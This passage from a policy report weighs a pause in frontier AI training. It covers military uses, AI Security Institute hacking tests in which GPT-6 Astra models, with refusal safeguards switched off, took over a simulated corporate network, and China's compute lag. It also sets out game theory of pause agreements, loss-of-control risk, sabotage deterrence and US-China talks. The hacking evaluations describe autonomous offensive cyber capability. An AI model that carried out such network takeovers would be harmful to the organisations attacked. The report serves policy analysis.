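| Imagery analysis | Moderate | Moderate | Large | Extra checks catch mistakes, but new vehicles, camouflage and sensors call for training |
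| Cyber defence | Moderate | Moderate | Large | Scaffolding helps a lot and extra compute may not; intruders learn what the model misses |
| Cyber offence | Large | Moderate | Moderate | Longer runs find more flaws, and agents can test them; defenders repair the ones that similar models find |
| Autonomous weapons | Small | Moderate to large | Large | Little computing power on board; enemies adapt within weeks or months |

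## What would a rival gain by continuing to train?

The ratings for those six missions assume that rivals have stopped training too. If one country paused and a rival carried on, the rival's hackers, analysts and planners would eventually have models a generation or two newer. That could matter a great deal in cyber operations, where models went from failing every time to succeeding every time on the same test network in one recent generation. Public tests show no comparable jump for most other military work.

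The most likely rival is China, which is perhaps six months behind the United States in models and much further behind in chips. An 18-month American pause could put China far ahead or leave the two countries nearly level, depending mostly on how fast Chinese developers could advance with nobody ahead of them.

### Taking over a hardened network

The best measurement of how much a new generation of models adds comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well models can hack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never took it over.

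The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier test networks, but it left none in this one, so the models had to find their own way through with only the general goal of compromising the company.

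| Model | Complete takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None in any attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its test networks before.

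The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so customers of the public versions couldn't expect the same results. Testing without safeguards is appropriate for judging what a rival state could do, because a government that trained its own model would be unlikely to make it refuse to help its own hackers.

In other respects the test was easier than an attack on a military network. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding to intrusions. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they effectively began with a foothold, though without login credentials. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

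The Astra models can therefore take over a well-built but unwatched network from the inside. This test did not establish whether they could break in from the outside or avoid a security team's attention. A small defence contractor may well have a network like Zero Energy, but a command headquarters should have people watching its network. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！* (陈, 2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and even likely, that the newest models could breach some British companies' networks.

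The results probably exaggerate the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models. They count only complete takeovers, so a model that nearly succeeded scores the same as one that made no progress. The institute accepted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol is also OpenAI's cheaper line, according to Thesis9, so the Astra models may have done better partly because they are bigger.

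Tests on real software and hardware show a large but less absolute jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous hacking skills, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the "elite" tasks. In a separate test of complete attacks, the success rate rose from 27% to 59%. On most of these measures, the success rate roughly doubled in one generation.

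Progress earlier in the year was similarly fast. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute found that it finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also became the first model to take over a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

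A defender could use its frozen model to repair flaws before the rival's newer model arrived, but might not do so fast enough. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An intelligence agency that could exploit such a weakness before its targets changed their encryption might read messages they believed were secure, perhaps including some it had recorded years earlier.

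The companies have not named any algorithm and are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how useful the weaknesses would be to a spy. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

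American officials have been less consistent. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but on the same day it and two other federal bodies said jointly that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be accurate if the weaknesses are expensive to exploit, because a state might pay a great deal to read a few military messages long before criminals could afford to read anyone's email.

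The announcement still matters for a pause because two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other. They did not say whether they found the same weaknesses, but a third developer with equally capable models would probably find some too. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so an American pause would not have removed them. If the United States had stopped before training those models, a rival that continued might have found them first and kept them secret. If both countries had stopped, the weaknesses would probably have stayed hidden longer, though human mathematicians could also have found them. Once armed forces have moved to the new standards, knowing about the weaknesses will be much less useful to a rival, except for reading old recordings.

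### Smaller jumps in other military work

Hacking gives quick feedback and produces results that a small team can use immediately, and few other military tasks do both. Without better scaffolding, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by at most 14.5 percentage points in the office tests described earlier, and faster office work by a rival would do its opponent little harm.

A better model might find more targets or make fewer targeting mistakes, but the rival would still need satellites to see the targets and missiles to hit them. If the rival has enough missiles for 100 strikes a day, a model that proposes 700 targets instead of 350 would mainly help it choose a better 100. That could be valuable in a war between equals, but nobody has published a comparison of how well two generations of models make that choice.

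A rival could distil its new frontier model into one small enough to run on a drone, but enemy jamming and camouflage would often affect the drone's performance more than the quality of the original model.

The gain in weapons research is harder to judge. The New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned that AI had been used to design a virus not found in nature, which could lead to a medicine or a weapon. A rival that kept training might do this kind of research much faster. It would still have to make and test whatever its models designed, so its armed forces would probably not benefit until years later, possibly after a short pause had ended.

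### China's lag and its open models

American experts usually say China is six months behind, based on their impression of models in general. Britain's measurements are more precise, but they cover only cyber skills and only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks against whole networks, it was almost seven months behind. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

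These figures may not hold for the models that matter most. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The institute warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will make the same leap. The NCSC nonetheless thinks open models with hacking abilities like those of the Astra models are likely by 2027, 陈 reported, but that forecast assumes the past lag will continue. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, named GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among newer Chinese releases in September.

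*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, thought China might be closer to its own Mythos "than many U.S. policymakers hope". Outsiders cannot check this, since a Chinese developer might keep such a model secret. American companies also have unreleased models, including those that found the cryptographic weaknesses. The lag between the best models on each side could therefore be shorter or longer than six months.

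Chinese models are cheap to run. At list prices, a long attempt on one of the institute's test networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state short of chips could make many more attempts with such a model, but that helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

Open release would also spread the benefits of a Chinese lead. A training moratorium would not prohibit the Pentagon from downloading a Chinese model that was better than its own frozen ones. But Pentagon security officials would have good reason to fear hidden flaws, and the Chinese government might end open releases once Chinese developers were ahead.

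Russia has no developer close to the frontier, so it would gain little from its own training during a pause. Its hackers could use open Chinese models. An American pause would matter to them mainly if China kept releasing better ones.

### Chips, buildings and power

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of China's largest for AI. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that it has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

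They estimated the power supply of Horinger's buildings from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Horinger could still train a very large model, but slowly. At MIRI's rate for H100s, the site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks if every chip worked on one run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 20 weeks, compared with ten days at Colossus 2. These estimates are optimistic, because it is difficult to keep tens of thousands of Huawei chips working together efficiently.

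The shortage extends well beyond one site. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's total output of compute is therefore roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030 because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

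Buildings are much less of a problem. China has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, against 56 in the United States (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues visited another site in Inner Mongolia and found that builders had finished the first 120 megawatts within a year, at a fifth of American costs (2026, *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*). If China got many more advanced chips, it could probably house them quickly.

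China already gets some of its compute from abroad. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one of Nvidia's chips to China, then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some American companies have also concluded that they are allowed to sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating outside China. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia therefore understates the compute that Chinese developers can use.

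### Language models in the Chinese armed forces

A better model would help China's armed forces only if they could use it, and public evidence shows that they want to. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), dating from 2023 and 2024. Many of the suppliers came from outside the traditional state-owned arms industry. Chinese officers, like American ones, apparently look to civilian companies for much of their AI.

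Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. Reuters had earlier reported that researchers with PLA ties had adapted an old version of Meta's open Llama model for military intelligence work. The tenders show what offices wanted to buy and the research shows what could be built in a laboratory, but neither shows how many Chinese officers use a language model every day or how long a new one takes to reach them.

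The PLA must also move models onto closed networks, train staff and connect old databases. If this takes a year, a Chinese lead in models would reach most PLA offices about a year later. PLA hackers could use a new model much sooner, as the NSA did with Mythos.

### The arithmetic of a unilateral pause

Suppose the United States leads by *L* months and pauses for *T* months while China keeps training. In each month of the pause, China makes as much progress as the American frontier used to make in *s* months. At the end, the remaining American lead is

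*L* − *sT*.

With a six-month lead and an 18-month pause, the United States ends up 12 months behind if China moves at the old American speed (*s* = 1), and three months behind if China moves at half that speed (*s* = 0.5). A lead of *L* months disappears after *L*/*s* months.

| China's speed, *s* | Six-month lead gone after | Position after a 6-month pause | Position after an 18-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
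| 0.25 | 24 months | 4.5 months ahead | 1.5 months ahead |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| 1 | 6 months | Level | 12 months behind |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 1.2 months behind | 15.6 months behind |

In hacking, a rival's lead in months can be converted into a difference in task length. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 12 months behind its rival would manage tasks about a sixth as long, and a model three months behind would manage tasks about two thirds as long. As recently as November 2025, the institute put the doubling time at eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at that slower rate, a model 12 months behind would manage tasks only about a third as long.

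The formula assumes that the pausing side makes no progress. But American engineers could keep improving scaffolding, and companies could release models they had already finished, which might add several months to *L*. China could use better scaffolding too, so only the finished models clearly favour the United States.

The deficit need not be permanent, either. If American developers resumed training with far more chips and progressed twice as fast as China, they would make up a 12-month deficit in a year. An intelligence agency might still lose a great deal during that year, since it couldn't recover secrets that China had already stolen.

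### What sets China's speed

The AI Security Institute's two estimates of the lag give a rough value for *s* in the recent past. The midpoint fell from eight months for open models released around May 2025 to five and a half months for those released in June 2026. If the earlier models were mostly Chinese, as seems likely, Chinese developers covered about 15.5 months of American progress in 13 months, so *s* was about 1.2. The institute's ranges allow values from about 0.9 to 1.5. All of these speeds come from a period when Chinese developers were following American ones.

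Following the leader in AI takes fewer resources than leading. Horinger has a fourteenth of the compute of Colossus 2. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI cited, a developer with that disadvantage would need about 2.4 years to match the leader's current models by waiting for better methods alone. China's lag is closer to six months. American companies may put much less of their compute into a single training run than the size of their biggest site suggests, and Chinese developers may be more efficient, but some of the gap between 2.4 years and six months probably comes from learning from the leader.

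Distillation, or training a model on another's answers, is one way a rival could learn from American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic wants strict export controls, which gives it a reason to stress such copying, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the Chinese models. American models would stay in service during a pause, so Chinese developers could keep distilling them. Those developers would eventually have little left to learn this way, because distillation helps least where the copied model is weak.

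Theft works faster, because spies who copied the parameters of the best unreleased American model would bring *L* to zero in a day. If the rival then trained at half speed during an 18-month pause, the United States would end up nine months behind instead of three. According to the US Justice Department, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms. Stolen designs like these could raise *s* by helping China build its own systems, but they would help more slowly than a stolen model.

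Chinese developers also imitate published methods, though they don't always need them. OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 and kept the details of its method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published much of its own method. Knowing that something is possible seems to help a competitor even when the inventor doesn't explain how it works.

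Chips would matter more once China was in front. It would have to try many ideas, most of which would fail, and each serious trial would use computing power, which China has little of. AI could partly make up for this shortage by doing more of the research, as it has begun to do in American companies. But the AI systems would need chips for their experiments too, so China's speed could fall well below 1 after it drew level and then rise again as its models improved.

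### Would an American pause slow China?

People who think a unilateral pause would be safe can argue that American companies supply much of what Chinese developers use to catch up. If those companies stopped, Chinese developers would soon have no better models to distil, fewer new methods to copy and less pressure to hurry, so they would slow down even if their government never decided to stop.

This argument is strongest for the period after China draws level. Suppose Chinese developers keep up a speed of 1.2 while they are behind and slow to 0.5 once nobody is ahead of them. They catch up after five months. During the remaining 13 months of an 18-month pause, they move 6.5 months ahead, instead of the 15.6 months they would have gained at their earlier speed. The United States would end the pause level only if China made no progress at all after catching up.

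China might not slow down that much. The AI Security Institute sees hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos Preview in the same month, so OpenAI evidently did not have to study Mythos first. Chinese developers could train models with similar skills through ordinary training, without copying an American model.

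China's hardware would also keep improving during an American halt to training. Huawei plans a sevenfold gain in performance over two generations of chips, according to Somala and Bye. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cited with approval, argued in December that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies have an interest in continuing their research, but their independent discoveries support her point.

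There has been no direct test, because American developers have never paused while China kept training. The lag measurements all come from years when both countries were advancing, so they are consistent both with China depending heavily on American models and with China doing nearly as well without them. An American planner would therefore have to choose the length of a pause without knowing *s*, the rate at which China would progress during it. A six-month pause would erase at most the present American lead if *s* stayed at or below 1, but an 18-month pause would preserve a lead only if *s* averaged less than a third.

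## Would a pause hold without rival restraint?

Pausing would be much less risky for the United States if China stopped training too. But each government would have to decide whether to stop, and later whether to resume, without being sure what the other was doing. American officials who reject a pause usually argue that China would carry on. This is a good reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't settle what the United States should do if China were willing to stop. That depends on how dangerous its leaders think more capable AI would be, and how much they would value being ahead.

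### Pause or train

Suppose the United States and China must each choose to pause or train without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the American payoff, then the Chinese one. Higher is better, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | China pauses | China trains |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States trains** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by training and 3 by pausing. If China trains, the United States gets 1 by training and 0 by pausing. Training is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both train and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help in a single round, because each side does better by breaking them.

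The political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* explains why states that only want to be safe often end up threatening each other. It compares the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, a game based on a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so nobody gains by leaving while the others stay. But a hunter who suspects another is about to leave should go after a hare himself.

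If training is dangerous enough, the prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt. Suppose that training more capable models brings a 20% chance of losing control of them, which would be worth −10 to each country no matter which one did the training. Training while the other country pauses is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2, which is less than the 3 from a joint pause. The table below gives one country's payoffs under that assumption and two others.

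| Outcome for one country | No danger | 20% chance of disaster if anyone trains | 20% if one trains, 30% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trains and the rival pauses | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both train | 1 | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| It pauses and the rival trains | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Best choice | Train | Do what the rival does | Pause |

With the danger fixed at 20%, a country should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If it expects the rival to train, it should train too, because the danger exists either way and training lets it compete for the advantage.

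In the last column, racing makes disaster more likely, perhaps because competing developers cut corners. If joining the race raises the chance of disaster from 20% to more than about 27%, a country does better to pause even while its rival trains. So people who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about pausing alone if they differ on how much danger their own country's training adds.

A belief in a large military advantage has the opposite effect. If having the only new models is worth 10 instead of 5, training while the rival pauses is worth 6 even with a 20% chance of disaster, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A leader who takes the danger quite seriously might still want to train. The public evidence for such a large advantage is much stronger in cyber operations than in other military work.

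The two governments may also see the situation as different games. If the United States saw a stag hunt and China saw a prisoner's dilemma, China would train, and the United States would have to train too once it realised this.

Jervis thought that states have the most trouble cooperating when attack is easier than defence and preparations for the two look the same. Frontier AI comes close to this situation. The NSA can use the same model to find flaws in American and Chinese networks, so Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that an American training run was for defence.

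He also argued that a state can risk cooperating if being cheated would do it little harm, since it can then wait for clear evidence before responding. A government could limit the harm by repairing its networks during a pause and keeping its developers ready to restart.

### The threat of resuming

A pause would last months or years, so a country that cheated would have to face its rival's response. This makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

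Let *T* be the payoff for cheating alone, *R* for joint restraint and *P* for joint racing. Suppose a country cheats for *k* periods before the other detects it and resumes training, after which both race for good. A government gives the next period a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. This weight is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last.

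A country that keeps its word gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, worth [*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*]/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1), the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must therefore be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period, about 0.79 if it takes three, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve.

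These numbers are not very hard to meet. If each period is three months and a government gives the next quarter 95% of the weight of this one, it would gain by cheating only if it could hide its training for more than three years. But if cheating were worth 20 instead of 5, hiding it for a little over six months would be enough. Restraint therefore depends at least as much on how much a government could gain by cheating as on how much it values the future.

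The condition fails if a single lead is decisive, because the cheat then never suffers the punishment. Its head start might let it disable the rival's data centres, or improve its models so quickly that the rival could never catch up. Suppose that there is a probability *q* that the head start is decisive, in which case the cheat keeps getting *T* for ever. Restraint then requires

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/[(1 − *q*)(*T* − *P*)].

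If breaking the pause offers a one-in-four chance of a decisive lead and detection takes three periods, a government's discount factor δ must be at least 0.87 for it to have enough reason to comply. If the chance is one in two, δ must be 1, so a government that discounts the future at all doesn't have enough reason to comply.

A few months' head start doesn't look decisive today, since even a model that can take over an unmonitored network can't sink a fleet. That could change if AI did most AI research, because an early lead might then grow by itself. Supporters of a pause worry most about this same development, so a pause would be hardest to maintain when they most want one.

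The formula also leaves out the loss to the country that was cheated, whose payoff was 0 in the first table. The size of that loss doesn't affect the other country's temptation to cheat, but it matters a great deal to a defence ministry deciding whether to join a pause. If an undetected violation could cause its country to lose a war, the ministry might refuse to join even if it thought a violation unlikely.

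### American officials on stopping

In May 2023, John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a conference in Baltimore that he opposed the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute's open letter had called for a few weeks earlier. He said potential adversaries overseas would not stop if the United States did. He also suggested that a global halt would be virtually impossible, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development*.

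Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, told the same conference that the United States would lose its leadership in AI if development stopped for six months. He was thinking more of the country's position than of his department's needs. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* reports that he also said "clean data and a dashboard" would satisfy the vast majority of the demand for AI he had heard. He feared that people would trust language models too much, without good safeguards or any way to validate them. A pause might have helped with safeguards and validation, but he wanted the Pentagon to work on them while development continued.

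At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He was less certain three months later, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China did not pause as well, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

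President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. He posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Around the same time he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress" (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). In November he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

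Sherman's argument is sound, but a country should answer training with training in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell from his remark which game he thought he was in. Someone would have to ask officials whether they would still train if they were confident that China had stopped. Vance's answer leaves room for a joint pause, but Trump's slogan leaves very little, because if the winner takes everything, a rival's pause is a chance to pull ahead.

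Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the AI diplomacy with China, seems closer to Trump. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. On that view, a joint pause would be worthwhile only if it preserved the American lead, which would give China less reason to agree to it.

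### A treaty, a pause alone or sabotage

MIRI and other advocates of a treaty believe that nobody would win a race to build AI much more capable than today's, because whoever built it would lose control of it. If every government believed this, none would want to cheat. The advocates don't expect such agreement, which is why MIRI's draft treaty relies so heavily on inspection. A government that considers the danger exaggerated would still expect to gain from training in secret.

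AI companies have a similar problem with each other. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), described Anthropic and OpenAI as being in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. He also saw fatalism in the industry, where people tend to assume that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible. An indefinite pause therefore seems pointless to them, and slowing down is the most they can hope for. Governments could ease the companies' dilemma by imposing the same limits on all of them, but no authority can impose limits on both the United States and China.

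A few people have questioned whether a country needs a rival's agreement to pause. The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that the arms-race comparison fails if the winner is likely to destroy itself along with everyone else. Hurrying would then make no sense, whatever the other side did. An American pause might also slow China down somewhat.

The case for pausing alone is strongest for people who think the danger is very high and comes mostly from American training. The second belief isn't absurd, since the United States has the best models and far more chips. But once Chinese developers caught up, much of the danger would come from training the United States didn't control. By then the NSA would be asking for a better model. A president who had promised to wait 18 months would find it hard to refuse the request, and a successor who didn't share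 the original fear would have no reason to refuse it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes restraining rivals through threats instead of trust. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They dismissed a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

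"Superintelligence Strategy" expects deterrence to work better than a moratorium. It calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. The paper argues that the great powers are already more or less in this position, because an AI project is much easier to attack than to protect.

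A credible threat of sabotage would change the payoffs. Suppose a country that trains alone gets 5 if it succeeds but only 1 if its rival wrecks the run. If the rival has a better than even chance of wrecking it, training alone is worth less than the 3 the country would get if both held back. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, even if neither country believes AI is dangerous.

The threat of sabotage has to be credible, though. The United States would need to discover a secret Chinese project in time and be willing to attack a nuclear power over an AI model whose abilities it could only guess at. China would face the same decision about American projects that are not secret. Neither side has said how much training it would tolerate, so one could exceed the other's limit by accident. A developer could also spread a training run over many sites, which would make it harder to sabotage.

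This proposal would affect the armed forces very differently from a moratorium. It aims to prevent a bid for dominance and leaves ordinary progress alone, so agencies would continue to get new models until a rival felt threatened enough to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors also wanted the United States to compete hard, for example by making more AI chips at home. Pentagon planners would probably find the proposal easier to accept than a pause, but it would give safety researchers less of the time a pause is meant to provide.

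### China's answer to the slowdown call

Forlini wrote that both presidents had rejected a slowdown. The evidence is weaker for Xi Jinping than for Trump because it consists mainly of comments by a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun. According to Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), a reporter asked Guo about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. He was answering an accusation against China and did not say what China would do if the United States offered to stop training.

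Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was much more hostile. It accused the American executives of trying to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Amodei had asked for limits on the pace of Chinese development while supporting export controls on chips and stronger measures against distillation. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, one of the analysts the newspaper interviewed, said the aim was to preserve American advantage and "consolidate technological hegemony".

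The newspaper also compared Anthropic's request with its conduct. The company had recently agreed to spend heavily on computing, including more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Its plans for a stock-market listing that could raise $100 billion had become public the day before the essay appeared. These plans are a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic expected to stop soon, and some Americans had similar doubts. Global Times quoted David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that established companies wanted rules to hold back their competitors.

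Other facts fit a purely commercial motive less well. Shares in AI companies fell after the call, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, as Connor Martin pointed out. The executives may well have been both worried about safety and pleased that their proposal would protect their position. Their motive hardly matters to Beijing, because a freeze would keep China behind either way.

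In the repeated game, suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to the United States, which is ahead, but only 2 to China. If detection takes three periods, China needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.91 to keep to the agreement, while the United States needs 0.79. If China expected to overtake the United States within a year or two, joint restraint might be worth less to it than racing, and no amount of patience would make it agree.

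George Chen, who advises businesses on China at The Asia Group, told Forlini that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and would follow his own agenda. Paul Triolo, who does the same at the consultancy DGA, thought that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on frontier model safety, but that any agreement was a long way off. The two countries hadn't yet settled basic matters such as which models to test and how.

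Chinese suspicion of American motives predated Amodei's essay. Before the September summit, state media and commentators were already saying that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026). The Chinese government still took part in the talks, and by 28 September it was calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). It seems to object less to discussing safety than to American companies deciding how fast China may develop AI.

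### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, but none of the published results limits AI training. Their May meeting in Beijing helped bring AI into the two countries' strategic dialogue, according to a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai. In September, officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

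Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

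The incident channel is the most practical result, but much about it is still vague. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

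In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

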